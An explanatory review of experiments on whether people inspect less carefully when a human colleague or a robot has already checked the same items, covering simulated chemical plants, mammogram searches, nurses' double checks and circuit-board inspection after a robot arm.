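# Experiments on how carefully people inspect work that a robot or AI also checks

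## What the experiments test and how they measure effort

In electronics manufacturing, a robot arm may scan a part for defects before a person inspects it. On a circuit board, for example, the robot puts a red mark around each crack, scratch or soldering fault it detects. The person then confirms the correct marks, removes the wrong ones and looks for defects the robot missed. The robot does not tire, but it can overlook the finest cracks or mistake a grain of dust for one, and people are fairly good at telling dust from cracks. The pairing only works well if the person still searches the areas the robot left unmarked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) recreated this situation in a laboratory in *Lean back or lean in?*. Other researchers have run related experiments with pairs of people, with AI software that sorts good parts from bad, and with computer marks on X-ray images. All of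 these experiments test whether people inspect less carefully when someone or something else inspects the same item.

A *second checker* inspects an item that a person or machine has already inspected. Hospitals and airports also rely on second checkers. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram, a second nurse recalculates a dose, or a second screener looks at a suspicious bag.

### Why two checks should beat one

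The argument for a second check is that it can catch defects the first one misses. The *detection rate* is the share of real defects that a checker finds. A checker with a detection rate of 70% misses 30% of the defects. A second, equally good checker who searches independently misses 30% of those, so 9% of the defects escape both and the pair finds 91%. Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that a third such checker raises the figure to 97.3%. In general, *n* independent checkers who each find a share *p* of the defects together find a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

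Two independent components that each fail one time in ten fail together one time in a hundred. Engineers have long used this reasoning, which they call redundancy, to justify duplicate parts in aircraft and power stations. People are rarely independent in this way, because they know about each other, and what one believes about the other can change how hard either works. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) contrasts this social-psychological view with the engineering view that safety rises linearly with the number of back-ups.

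Independence can also fail because some defects are hard to see, and a crack too faint for one checker is probably hard for the next one to see. Two people who both search as hard as they can may therefore fall short of 91%, so a shortfall alone is not evidence that either of them put in less effort.

How much would slackening cost? The best-known illustration comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan and concerns guards at nuclear sites, not inspectors. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities, and Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could backfire. One of the reasons was "social shirking", in which each guard does less in the belief that others will do the job. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out the terms of the illustration.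 A single guard is 75% effective, and each guard added to the force takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn then changes one assumption: each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 0.15. Putting both versions into the formula above gives these figures for the whole force:

| Guards | No slackening | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each added guard multiplies by 0.85 |
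|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 91.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 55.6% | 91.7% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0% | 91.2% |

In the subtractive version, two guards still do better than one, but they lose a little more than half of the gain that two independent guards would bring. Four guards do about as well as one, five do much worse, and six are useless. In the multiplicative version, the force's effectiveness never collapses. Bunn finds this version more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think a sixth guard makes the whole force useless. Bunn sees a bigger problem in the lack of public data on how strong the shirking is. The 15% is an assumption, chosen to show that a loss of this kind could matter. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* reports another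 objection, that extra guards may not count as redundancy because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. This objection applies less to inspection, since a second checker can search the whole item.

Two checkers can each become much less careful and still find more defects together than one careful person. If each finds 70% of the defects when working alone, both would have to drop to about 45% before the pair did no better than one person working alone. When a robot checks first, a less careful person seems to matter even less, judging by the total found, because the robot's detection rate doesn't drop. Suppose the robot finds 95 defects in 100. A person who finds four of the remaining five brings the total to 99, and a careless one who finds three brings it to 98. The total falls by only one, but twice as many defects reach the customer.

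### Why a second checker might look less carefully

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. In the classic demonstrations, people pulled less hard on a rope or clapped more quietly when they were in a group. The standard account comes from a review by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams (1993), who pooled the existing studies and proposed that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help produce a result they value. Loafing should therefore increase when nobody can identify and judge each person's contribution, when the partner performs well, when the person's work repeats the partner's, and when the task seems unimportant. Someone who inspects boards after a very good robot, and whose finds are counted only in a joint score, meets most of these conditions.

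A partner does not always reduce effort. People sometimes do simple, well-practised work better when others are present, or try to outdo a colleague when others can see who did what, and some work harder to make up for a weak partner. A second checker who has seen the first make mistakes may well search more thoroughly than someone working alone.

Complacency can also explain a careless second check, without any social motive. *Complacency* is checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable so far. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe it as a learned habit. They say that as people keep checking and finding nothing, they learn that checking is a waste of time, and their attention drifts to other things. A more reliable machine strengthens the habit. Researchers who study complacency usually treat the machine as a tool that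 a person supervises, and researchers who study loafing treat it as a teammate, but the behaviour on the factory floor is the same.

The third candidate is the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they work without a partner. In breast screening, about 3 to 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and a radiologist who has seen hundreds of healthy images in a row is more likely to miss the next tumour. Similarly, a robot that marks nearly every defect leaves very few for the second checker to find. The second checker might then miss them as often as someone working alone would when searching for equally rare targets.

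These explanations are hard to separate because a more accurate robot is a stronger partner, gives people more reason to trust it, and leaves fewer defects for them to find. But they suggest different remedies. If people loaf, recording what each person found and holding that person accountable should help. If they are complacent, letting them see the machine fail should help. If the problem is that defects are rare, neither would do much, and it would make more sense to add extra known defects to the stream, as airport security does when it projects fake weapons into X-ray images of bags.

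### How the experiments arrange the two checks

In a *parallel check*, two checkers watch the same process at the same time, like two pilots monitoring one autopilot. In a *sequential check*, they inspect the same item one after the other, like the two radiologists. The arrangement affects how careless a checker can be without consequences. In a parallel check, each checker can assume that the other is looking at that moment. In a sequential check, the second checker may or may not learn the first one's result.

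Marks are *passed on* when the second checker sees what the first one flagged, and *withheld* when the second checker starts from a clean image. (The papers call these arrangements nonblinded and blinded.) With marks withheld, each checker knows only that somebody else is doing the same job. With marks passed on, the first checker's work is open to judgement, which should discourage loafing according to Karau and Williams's account. If the marks are good, the second checker learns after a while that there is little to add. Cymek points out that the second checker can also look closely at the marked spots and skim everything else. The circuit-board robot passes its marks on, and so does most software that highlights suspicious areas for a human reader.

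When a second checker can see the first checker's marks, agreeing with a correct mark doesn't show whether the second would have found the defect alone. Only the defects that the first checker missed, called *critical defects*, show whether the second is really searching. Researchers therefore script the first checker's marks. In Cymek's experiment with marks passed on, participants believed that a colleague at a linked computer had gone first, but no computers were linked and the marks came from a prepared list. For the first three quarters of the session, every target was correctly marked. In the last quarter the marks stopped, as if the colleague had tired, leaving nine targets for the participant to find.

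Scripting the robot or AI gives every second checker a partner that makes the same mistakes. The partner has to be nearly perfect for people to come to rely on it, so there are few critical defects, the ones it misses, on which to test them. The circuit-board study had five for each person, so a single miss changed someone's score by 20 percentage points. Having the partner miss more defects would make the measurement steadier, but people would trust the partner less.

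### Effort and outcome

*Inspection effort* is what a person puts into the search. Experimenters can't observe it directly, so they record behaviour that reflects it. In the simulated mammograms that Cymek used, the image is blurred except for a small rectangle around the mouse pointer. Participants move the rectangle across the image to find a letter E hidden in grey noise, while the computer records how much of the image they uncover and how long they search. Both measures are necessary because a hurried person can save effort either by rushing over the whole image or by searching only part of it carefully.

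In other tasks, experimenters measure effort by counting checks. Cymek and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system announced, for example, that the temperature in a reaction chamber was too high. Verifying the announcement required two separate raw readings, each of which the participant had to click to open. The experimenters counted a full cross-check only when the participant had opened both.

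The main outcome measure is the number of defects found. It has to be reported with the number of false alarms, meaning marks on harmless spots, because someone who marks every shadow will catch nearly every defect without inspecting carefully. Both numbers also help in interpreting differences between groups. If second checkers find fewer defects and raise fewer false alarms, they may be searching less, or they may only have become more reluctant to mark a spot.

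A person can sweep the mouse over every part of a board at the usual speed and still fail to notice a crack. This *looking without noticing* also happens outside the laboratory. *Lean back or lean in?* cites a study of airline pilots in which most looked at the display showing the autopilot's current mode but did not realise that the mode was wrong for the situation. A study that measures only effort, such as the time and area logged by a mouse, can miss this kind of lapse in attention. If a study measures only outcome, it doesn't show whether a person who missed a defect skipped that part of the board or looked straight at it.

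Most of these experiments also ask people afterwards how hard they tried. The answers are useful mainly as a sign of whether people know they slackened, but volunteers who receive money or course credit have an obvious reason to say they did their best.

### Why a study needs people who work alone

Loafing means making less effort with a partner than alone, so a study that looks only at second checkers cannot detect it. If they find six defects in ten, the partner may be the cause, or the task may just be hard. To find out which, researchers randomly assign some people to a *solo condition*, a comparison group that inspects the same items without a partner.

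Comparing people who have partners with people who work alone also guards against mistaking practice or fatigue for loafing. In Cymek's experiment with marks withheld, the average time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter of the session to 6.9 in the last. Participants with and without partners sped up in the same way, so the drop was not evidence that partners were coming to rely on each other.

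Including a group of people who inspect alone lets researchers make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Comparing the second checker with the solo inspector shows whether having a partner reduces individual effort, while comparing the pair's combined finds with the solo inspector's shows whether the second check helped. The pair can find more even when individuals put in less effort, and the pair's result usually matters most to a factory or hospital.

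A solo condition cannot show which feature of the partnership made the difference. When the partner's marks are passed on, the second checker has a partner, sees marks on the screen, and has found hardly any defects unaided before the critical ones appear, whereas the solo inspector has been finding defects throughout. Separating these influences requires further comparison groups, such as people who see the same marks but believe they are working alone, or people who search alone for defects as rare as those the partner leaves unmarked.

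## Experiments with two human checkers

Psychologists compared people who check in pairs with people who check alone long before anyone replaced the partner with a robot. Much of this work is about how people supervise machines. Cockpits have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses, but until the late 1990s researchers who studied how people supervise automation had nearly always tested one person at a time.

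### Two people watching one machine

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students in a simulated cockpit, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended a response. The instructions warned everyone that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it recommended a response that the map or gauges contradicted. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events, but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for radio and navigation duties.

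On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of the events, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, and a gain that large should have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. The events were easy to see. In a companion experiment, students without an automated aid missed only 0.18 of six. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the wrong recommendations people followed from 3.84 under ordinary training to 2.59, but it didn't help them notice unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same pattern of results in a journal article in 2000.

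The experiment doesn't show why the second person added nothing. Skitka had no record of how closely either student watched the gauges, so the co-pilots may have loafed, or the multiplication may have kept them busy.

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin used a simulated chemical plant in which every check takes a click, so the computer can count the checks. Domeinski and three colleagues (2007) told some participants that a crewmate was watching the same automated process, and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, did the same with 46 people. In both studies, participants with a crewmate checked the automation less often than people working alone and were more likely to miss its failures. Neither study could show whether a pair still did better than one person, because the people working alone already checked almost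 everything.

Cymek and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to answer that. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, did three jobs at once for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another within ten seconds, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised the automated system. Each of the system's 144 announcements disappeared after five seconds unless the participant started to check it, and each reading the participant opened added three seconds. Checking therefore took time away from the other two jobs. In half of the design, participants worked alone. In the other half, the experimenters introduced two participants to each other, seated them side by side behind a partition, and told them that they shared responsibility for the supervision but not for the other jobs, and that only the pair's result would count.

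People with a partner fully checked 84.6 announcements on average, compared with 112.3 for people working alone. If partners made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred. The gap grew over the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. Afterwards, the two groups rated their motivation similarly.

The experimenters counted an announcement as checked by a pair if at least one partner had checked it. The pairs scored 125.0, which was not significantly better than the 112.3 of one person alone. Two people who each checked as often as the solo group, and chose independently what to check, would have covered about 137, so the pairs got roughly half of the gain that full effort would have brought. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing had cancelled the benefit of the second person, but the sample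 was too small to show that. If the groups were equal in size, there were only nine pairs. The degrees of freedom in the published test, which reflect how many separate scores went into it, fit 36 scores, so the analysis seems to have entered each pair's score twice. That would make the pairs' advantage look more certain than it is. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how often people checked but not what they caught.

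Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) filled that gap with two more multitasking experiments, in which the automation did fail. Some people with partners heard that only the team's performance would be evaluated. They made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even together, a pair did no better than one person. Others expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. That expectation was enough for them to check and find failures about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. A similar promise of feedback had reduced loafing in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

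A 25% loss per person cancels the benefit of a second checker only when the task is easy enough that someone working alone finds at least about 89% of the failures. Two people who each drop from 89% to 67% find 89% between them. When someone working alone finds just 40%, two people who each drop to 30% still find 51%. A second checker can therefore be useless in a control room but clearly help in a hard visual search, such as the search for a faint tumour, even if people loaf equally in both.

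### One inspection after the other

Cymek and Manzey (2022) adapted the chemical plant task to sequential checks, with product quality control as the shared job. In one experiment, second checkers couldn't see the first checker's marks, and according to Cymek's summary, neither checker put in less effort than people working alone. In the other, second checkers saw the marks of a highly reliable partner. They checked far fewer products and found fewer of the deficient ones, while first checkers kept up their effort. The second checkers didn't put more effort into the parallel job they alone were responsible for, so they hadn't just moved their attention to where it was more useful. In both experiments, pairs still checked more products and found more deficient ones than a single person.

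Participants in the plant had other jobs to do, whereas a radiologist or a baggage screener usually has only the images. Cymek (2024) therefore repeated the pair of experiments with the simulated mammograms, without being sure in advance how the change would affect loafing. A lighter workload might make loafing less tempting, but the marks on the images might make it more tempting because they save the second checker more effort. A mark on an image shows exactly where to look, whereas a mark in the plant showed only that a product was deficient, so the second checker had to go through all its readings to confirm it.

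Each participant searched the same 320 images, four at a time, for the letter E. Thirty-two images contained one or two Es, for 36 targets in all. The images also contained 92 Fs, which participants had to ignore. The frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36, which allowed about nine seconds per image, but participants could search for as long as they liked. To make the partner believable, Cymek had both team members log in before the program would start, and made the second checker wait about eight minutes while the first supposedly got ahead. Cymek told participants that only the team's combined result would be evaluated. Each pair's score combined the targets found by one participant assigned to go first and one assigned to go second.

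The first experiment withheld the marks and analysed 60 people, and the second passed them on and analysed 57. These are the averages, with targets counted out of nine:

| Measure | Solo | First checker | Second checker | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marks withheld** | | | | |
| Image area uncovered | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Targets found per quarter of the session | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
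| **Marks passed on** | | | | |
| Image area uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Targets found in the last quarter | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

When marks were withheld, the checkers showed no sign of loafing. First and second checkers uncovered as much of each image as people working alone and took about as long. They found slightly more targets, though the difference was not significant. When Cymek asked whether they had occasionally relied on their partner to get a short rest, the average answer was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

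The pairs found 70.9% of the targets, against 39.8% for one person. Someone working alone missed an average of 5.42 of nine targets, so two such people searching independently should find 1 − (5.42/9)², or 63.7%. (The paper prints 64.93%, an error that doesn't affect the conclusion.) The pairs exceeded this figure only because their members happened to find more individually than the solo group did. The same calculation with the members' own averages gives 72.6%, slightly more than the pairs achieved. With about 20 people in each group, the members' better scores may be luck.

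The pairs found more than one person did, but they also raised 3.0 false alarms over the 320 images, against 1.6 for one person, and spent 15.3 seconds on each image instead of 8.0. Cymek did not test a single inspector with twice the time, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from a second person and how much from longer searching.

Participants uncovered almost nine tenths of each image but found well under half of the targets, so the clear rectangle probably passed over most of the letter Es they missed without their noticing. The similar figures for area and time therefore don't rule out a difference in attention, though the similar numbers of targets found are evidence against one.

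When marks were passed on, the scripted partner marked every target for the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter. First checkers, who knew that a colleague would see their marks, took 8.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for the solo group and 7.0 for second checkers. Only the difference between first and second checkers was significant, and it is not evidence of loafing, because about two thirds of it came from first checkers taking longer than the solo group. In the last quarter, second checkers found 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets and the solo group found 3.21, a difference that was not significant.

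Second checkers did raise significantly fewer false alarms (marks on harmless items) over the session, 0.42 compared with 1.58 for the solo group and 3.84 for the first checkers. For three quarters of the session their partner had already marked every target, so any mark they added was wrong, and they may have learned to mark sparingly. They still marked real targets once their partner's marks stopped.

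The experiment could have missed some loafing. Cymek chose the sample size to detect large differences between groups, and with 19 people in each, a modest loss of effort could easily have gone undetected. Second checkers were slightly below the solo group on time, area and targets. They also agreed less than first checkers that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, with an average rating of 5.2 against 6.1 out of 7, a difference that just missed significance. A partner whose marks stop altogether is also easier to notice than one who misses a target now and then. The area that second checkers uncovered held steady or even rose in the last quarter, while it fell in the other groups, which Cymek attributes to the partner's misses. The experiment may therefore have measured how well people search after they have begun to doubt their partner.

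The pairs again did well, finding 67.3% of the targets in the last quarter. Cymek compares this with a prediction of 62.8%, based on the solo group's average over the whole session. The prediction for the last quarter alone is lower, at 58.6%. But these pairs are partly artificial, because the second checkers never saw the first checkers' marks. The first checkers were real participants who found about 45% of the targets, while the second checkers saw the marks of a scripted partner who found all of them for most of the session. Second checkers who saw the real marks would have learned quickly that many targets were left, and Cymek suggests that this might have made them work harder.

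Radiologists have faced the same choice of whether to pass marks on to the second checker. Cymek cites a Dutch breast-screening study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in which second readers who didn't know the first reader's verdict helped find slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. The study did not measure how hard the radiologists searched.

### Nurses checking each other's doses

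Nurses have more at stake when they check work than students who look for letters in grey noise. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a dose before a patient receives it, but the evidence that this helps is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) is a systematic review of 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double checks to fewer errors. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), two nurses caught more errors than one in a simulated emergency but still missed many.

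A trial published in 2026 looked directly for loafing. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the trial's lead author, Westbrook (2026), describes it as the first to test whether checks work better when nurses make them independently. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, worked in pairs, each pair in one of 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used both single checks and double checks, in random order. In the double checks, each nurse separately verified the drug, the dose and the other details. The researchers planted errors in the medicines, which gave the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

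Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses were statistically independent, double checks would catch 88.6% at the single-check rate, so the second nurse added about half of the expected gain. Some of the shortfall may come from errors that are hard for anyone to spot. The results also differed by experience. Among nurses with at least five years of practice, detection rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks. Among those with less experience, it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop that was not significant.

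To test for loafing, the researchers compared nurses' performance when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. The less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors alone. Cymek's first checkers showed no such drop, whether or not their marks were passed on to someone else. But Cymek's participants were strangers of equal skill, while a junior nurse may expect a senior colleague to catch whatever slips through. Similarly, hospital staff in interview studies that Cymek reviews say they feel less responsible for a dose that two people check, and tend to defer to authority.

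Westbrook's article, which argues for ending mandatory double checks, reports that each nurse was 10% less likely to detect the planted errors when working in a pair than when alone. The pairs still found more errors than single checkers, but took about five minutes longer on each set of medicines. Westbrook's stronger evidence comes from an earlier study on real wards, in which the team watched nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses carried out a truly independent one in only 1% of cases. In 93% of the checks they shared information as they went along, and the researchers found no link between double-checking and fewer errors.

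### What makes a second checker slacken

Visible marks probably made the difference in the sequential chemical-plant experiments because, without them, second checkers could not have learned that their own work was almost unnecessary. The nurses' behavior is harder to explain this way, since the less experienced ones checked less carefully as first checkers, when they had no marks to see, although they did know who their partner was.

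The partner's reliability also matters. Conte and Jacobs had people look for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. Those who followed a highly reliable reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not reduce their effort.

People also seem to judge a partner by the work they see rather than by reputation. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, had participants search ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks and pores. Some second checkers heard that their predecessor was highly experienced, and others heard only that there was one. In fact, the first inspector had found just 66% of the defects. Cymek reports that the two groups found equally many defects, while Bertović's own summary says that the second checkers did better. This suggests that warnings may not keep people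 alert and that praise may not make them careless, but the partner's mistakes in this experiment were plain to see. Second checkers can correct a false description only if they see enough mistakes, and a partner who finds 95% of the defects makes few.

The first checker passes marks on to a colleague and is therefore accountable to that person, which may be why Cymek's first checkers took extra time. Nobody inspects the second checker's work in the same way. Conte and Jacobs found that accountability improved both accuracy and time spent on the task, and that a person's position in the chain of checks could make that accountability clearer or vaguer. The feedback experiments in the chemical plant suggest telling second checkers that someone will also look at their individual results. However, those experiments used parallel checks, and Cymek only proposes the same measure for second checkers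 in sequential checks.

The effect of having other work to do is less certain. Second checkers loafed heavily in the chemical plant task, where they had parallel jobs, but not measurably in the mammogram task, where they had none. Cymek suspects that workload explains the difference, and cites research in which people handed more of a task to an algorithm when they were busy, and missed more of a machine's errors when they had several tasks than when they had one. But the theory of social loafing also gives a reason to expect the opposite, because people loaf more on easy tasks, where their own contribution looks dispensable, and a second checker with a single easy job has good reason to think the partner has already done it. The two tasks also differed in what a mark revealed and in how the work looked on the screen. Cymek recommends running the same inspection with and without parallel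 jobs to measure the effect of workload itself.

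## Experiments with a robot partner

The second checkers who loafed in the simulated chemical plant believed their nearly faultless partner was a person. People might loaf more with a robot partner, because a robot forms no opinion of them and people make less effort when nobody can judge what they contribute. They might also loaf less, if they don't think of the robot as a teammate.

Earlier research suggested that people treat machines as teammates to some extent. Clifford Nass and colleagues reported in 1996 that people easily come to see a computer as a team partner. In 2012, Riether, Hegel and colleagues gave people simple and complex tasks to do alone, with another person present, or with a robot present. The robot's presence affected performance much as a person's did.

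### Filling gift bags

Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), in *Social Loafing with Robots*, tested loafing directly. Participants filled gift bags with a set number of cotton balls in set colours and put the finished bags in a collection box. The researchers counted how many bags each participant filled in six minutes and how many of those were wrong. Some participants were paired with a robot, and others with a person who was secretly working for the experimenters. Everyone did the task in two ways. In one, the participant and the partner worked at the same time but separately. In the other, they shared a collection box, and participants were told that the pair had a common goal and would be evaluated together.

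Onnasch and Panayotidis expected people to loaf with either partner, and more with the robot because they would feel less need to justify their performance to it. But the numbers of bags and mistakes did not differ between the two partners or between separate and shared work. The only difference was that participants reported making the least effort when they shared the task with the robot. *Lean back or lean in?*, which Onnasch co-wrote, describes this more cautiously as a trend in the expected direction.

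Participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner. By Karau and Williams's account, they should therefore have loafed less with the robot. The researchers' own explanation, that people feel less judged by a robot, fits the low ratings better.

Onnasch and Panayotidis suggested that counting bags may be too crude a measure to detect a small loss of effort, or that participants barely felt part of a team. The task also differs from inspection because every bag a person fills adds to the total, however many the robot fills, whereas a second checker adds something only when the first has made a mistake. Someone filling bags therefore never learns that their work is almost unnecessary, unlike the second checkers in the chemical plant, who probably did.

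### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch designed the circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* to find out whether a reliable robot has the same effect as a reliable human colleague. They predicted, in a registration made beforehand, that people who inspected after a robot would search less of each board, spend less time on it and find fewer defects than people who inspected alone. They also predicted that people working with the robot would reduce their effort further as they learned how rarely it made mistakes.

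They recruited 44 students for course credit and analysed the results of 42, half women and half men, aged 22 to 30. The two they excluded had both worked with the robot. One regularly handled electronic components. The other had evidently not understood the task, because she re-marked every defect the robot had marked and found none of those it had missed.

Each participant inspected 320 images of circuit boards, four at a time, with a picture of a faultless board alongside for comparison. The defects were cracks in the top of a capacitor (a component that stores electric charge), scratches on the surface, and soldering faults that might cause a short circuit. As in Cymek's simulated mammograms, the images were blurred and participants uncovered them with the mouse, here through a clear square one fifth as wide as the image. The images came in four blocks of 80, with a break of at least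 a minute after each. In every block, three boards had two defects, 18 had one, and 59 had none, for a total of 24 defects.

The robot was Panda, an industrial arm. Participants walked past it on their way in and later watched it hold a webcam over a tray of nine boards, pausing about ten centimetres above each as if to photograph it. Two boxes stood next to the robot, one labelled for new boards and one for inspected boards, and a cable ran from the robot to the participant's computer. The participant then sat down behind a partition. During the practice round, Panda started on the boards and an experimenter kept supplying fresh trays. The participant could hear this but not see it.

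Panda had no software that could recognise a defect, and a script produced the marks on the screen. The participants all had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, but none expressed any doubts.

Panda checked all 320 boards in 30 minutes, and the experimenter then switched it off. The participants took about 90 minutes, so the robot was silent for most of the session, including the last block. During that time, the second checkers had only its picture and its marks on the screen to remind them of it.

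People in the solo condition saw the same demonstration and heard the same noises, but they believed that Panda was inspecting a different set of boards. This was a precaution. If a robot's mere presence can change how well people work, as Riether and colleagues found, then comparing people who had a robot in the room with people who didn't would have mixed up two influences. With Panda present for everyone, the groups differed mainly in whether they shared the task with it:

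| | Solo condition | Robot partner |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the study at sign-up | Visual inspection | Human–robot collaboration |
| Watched and heard Panda | Yes | Yes |
| Panda's supposed job | Inspecting other boards | Inspecting the same boards first |
| Heading on the screen | "Quality Control" | "Double-Check" |
| Picture of Panda on the screen | No | Yes |
| Defects already marked, blocks 1 to 3 | None | 72 of 72 |
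| Defects already marked, block 4 | None | 19 of 24 |

The studies had separate sign-up titles, so people knew in advance whether they would work with a robot, and different kinds of people may have chosen each study. The experimenters told the robot's partners to look for defects it had missed and to remove any wrong marks, so that the team would get the best possible result.

Panda appeared to detect 91 of the 96 defects in the session, or 94.8%. The five it missed were the critical defects, all in the last block. Because the robot kept marking most of the defects, a second checker had little chance of noticing that it had become less reliable. In Cymek's later mammogram experiment, by contrast, the partner stopped making marks altogether.

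### Equal effort, fewer defects found

Participants in both groups searched nearly all of each board, uncovering an average of 87.5% to 92.0% of the image in each block. This share fell slightly over the session, perhaps because people learned that defects never appeared in certain places. It fell slightly more among the robot's partners, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

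Search time followed the same pattern. Participants spent about 19 seconds on each image in the first block, 15 in the second, and 11 in the third and fourth. Both groups sped up together, and the researchers attributed this to practice. They ran statistical tests on area and time only for the first three blocks, before the robot started making mistakes. In the fourth, both groups' averages stayed in the same narrow range for area and at about the same level for time.

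The groups did differ on the five critical defects. People working alone found 4.23 of them on average, and the robot's partners found 3.30, a statistically significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.029). The gap looks larger when counted in misses, because the robot's partners missed more than twice as many (1.70 compared with 0.77). The five do not seem to have been unusually hard to see, since people working alone found about 85% of them and about 80% of all the defects over the session.

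Scores also varied much more among the robot's partners, with a standard deviation of 1.59 against 0.92 in the solo group. An average of 3.30 out of five with that much spread is possible only if at least one partner found all five and at least one found one or none, missing nearly everything the robot had missed. The decline was therefore uneven across the robot's partners.

The robot and the person together still did better than a person alone. In the last block, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and its human partners added 3.30 on average, for a total of 22.3 (93%) if they left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 19.3 in an average block. If the partners had searched as well as the people working alone, the total would have been 23.2 (97%). These totals depend on the robot's script, so they don't predict what a real robot would achieve.

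After the last block, participants rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. Both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search and thought they had done a very good job. They also said they had felt responsible for the task, and they neither agreed nor disagreed that their effort had slipped a little over time. None of the four ratings differed significantly between the groups. Participants who worked with the robot were as pleased with their work as the others, although they had missed a third of the defects that depended on them alone. They had received no feedback on their performance.

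Neither experiment found that people working with a robot both reported less effort and performed worse. In the gift-bag experiment, they reported less effort but performed just as well, whereas here they reported the same effort but performed worse.

### Why the same search found less

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had expected people working with the robot to put in less effort and therefore find fewer defects. People did find fewer defects, but the researchers found no drop in effort. In *Lean back or lean in?* they first consider whether people were going too fast to see the defects. They think this unlikely, because people working alone went just as fast and found most of them.

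The researchers favor the explanation that people looked without noticing. In their account, the robot's partners became less suspicious after three blocks in which it had marked every defect. They kept moving the clear square across each board but paid less attention to what appeared in it. The researchers compare this to a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, in which people supervised an automated aid. Some of them opened the readings that showed the aid was wrong but still followed it, and afterwards did not know what the readings had been.

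The amount of board uncovered supports this explanation. If defects could be anywhere and someone uncovered nine tenths of a board, the unseen tenth would contain about half a defect out of every five. The robot's partners missed 1.70 out of five, so most of the defects they missed had probably passed through the clear square. The mouse recordings could in principle show whether this happened for each person and defect, but the published results give only the average area uncovered per board.

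The researchers did not measure attention directly, but they suggest that a future study could do so with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. In 1995, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome proposed an index of mental engagement that compares fast brain waves with slower ones. The explanation would have direct support if this index fell as people got used to a reliable robot while their mouse movements stayed the same.

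If the explanation is right, a factory could not detect the problem by timing its inspectors or tracking how much of each part they look at, because careless inspectors would score as well as careful ones. Judging by the ratings, asking the inspectors wouldn't help either. The only measure that differed between the two groups was the number of known defects they missed.

### Limits the researchers name

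The researchers doubt that their participants felt much like part of a team. A partition separated them from the robot, and they never had to communicate with it. The researchers also did not ask them afterwards whether they had thought of it as a partner. A stronger sense of teamwork might have produced more loafing, and the researchers propose varying that sense of teamwork in future studies.

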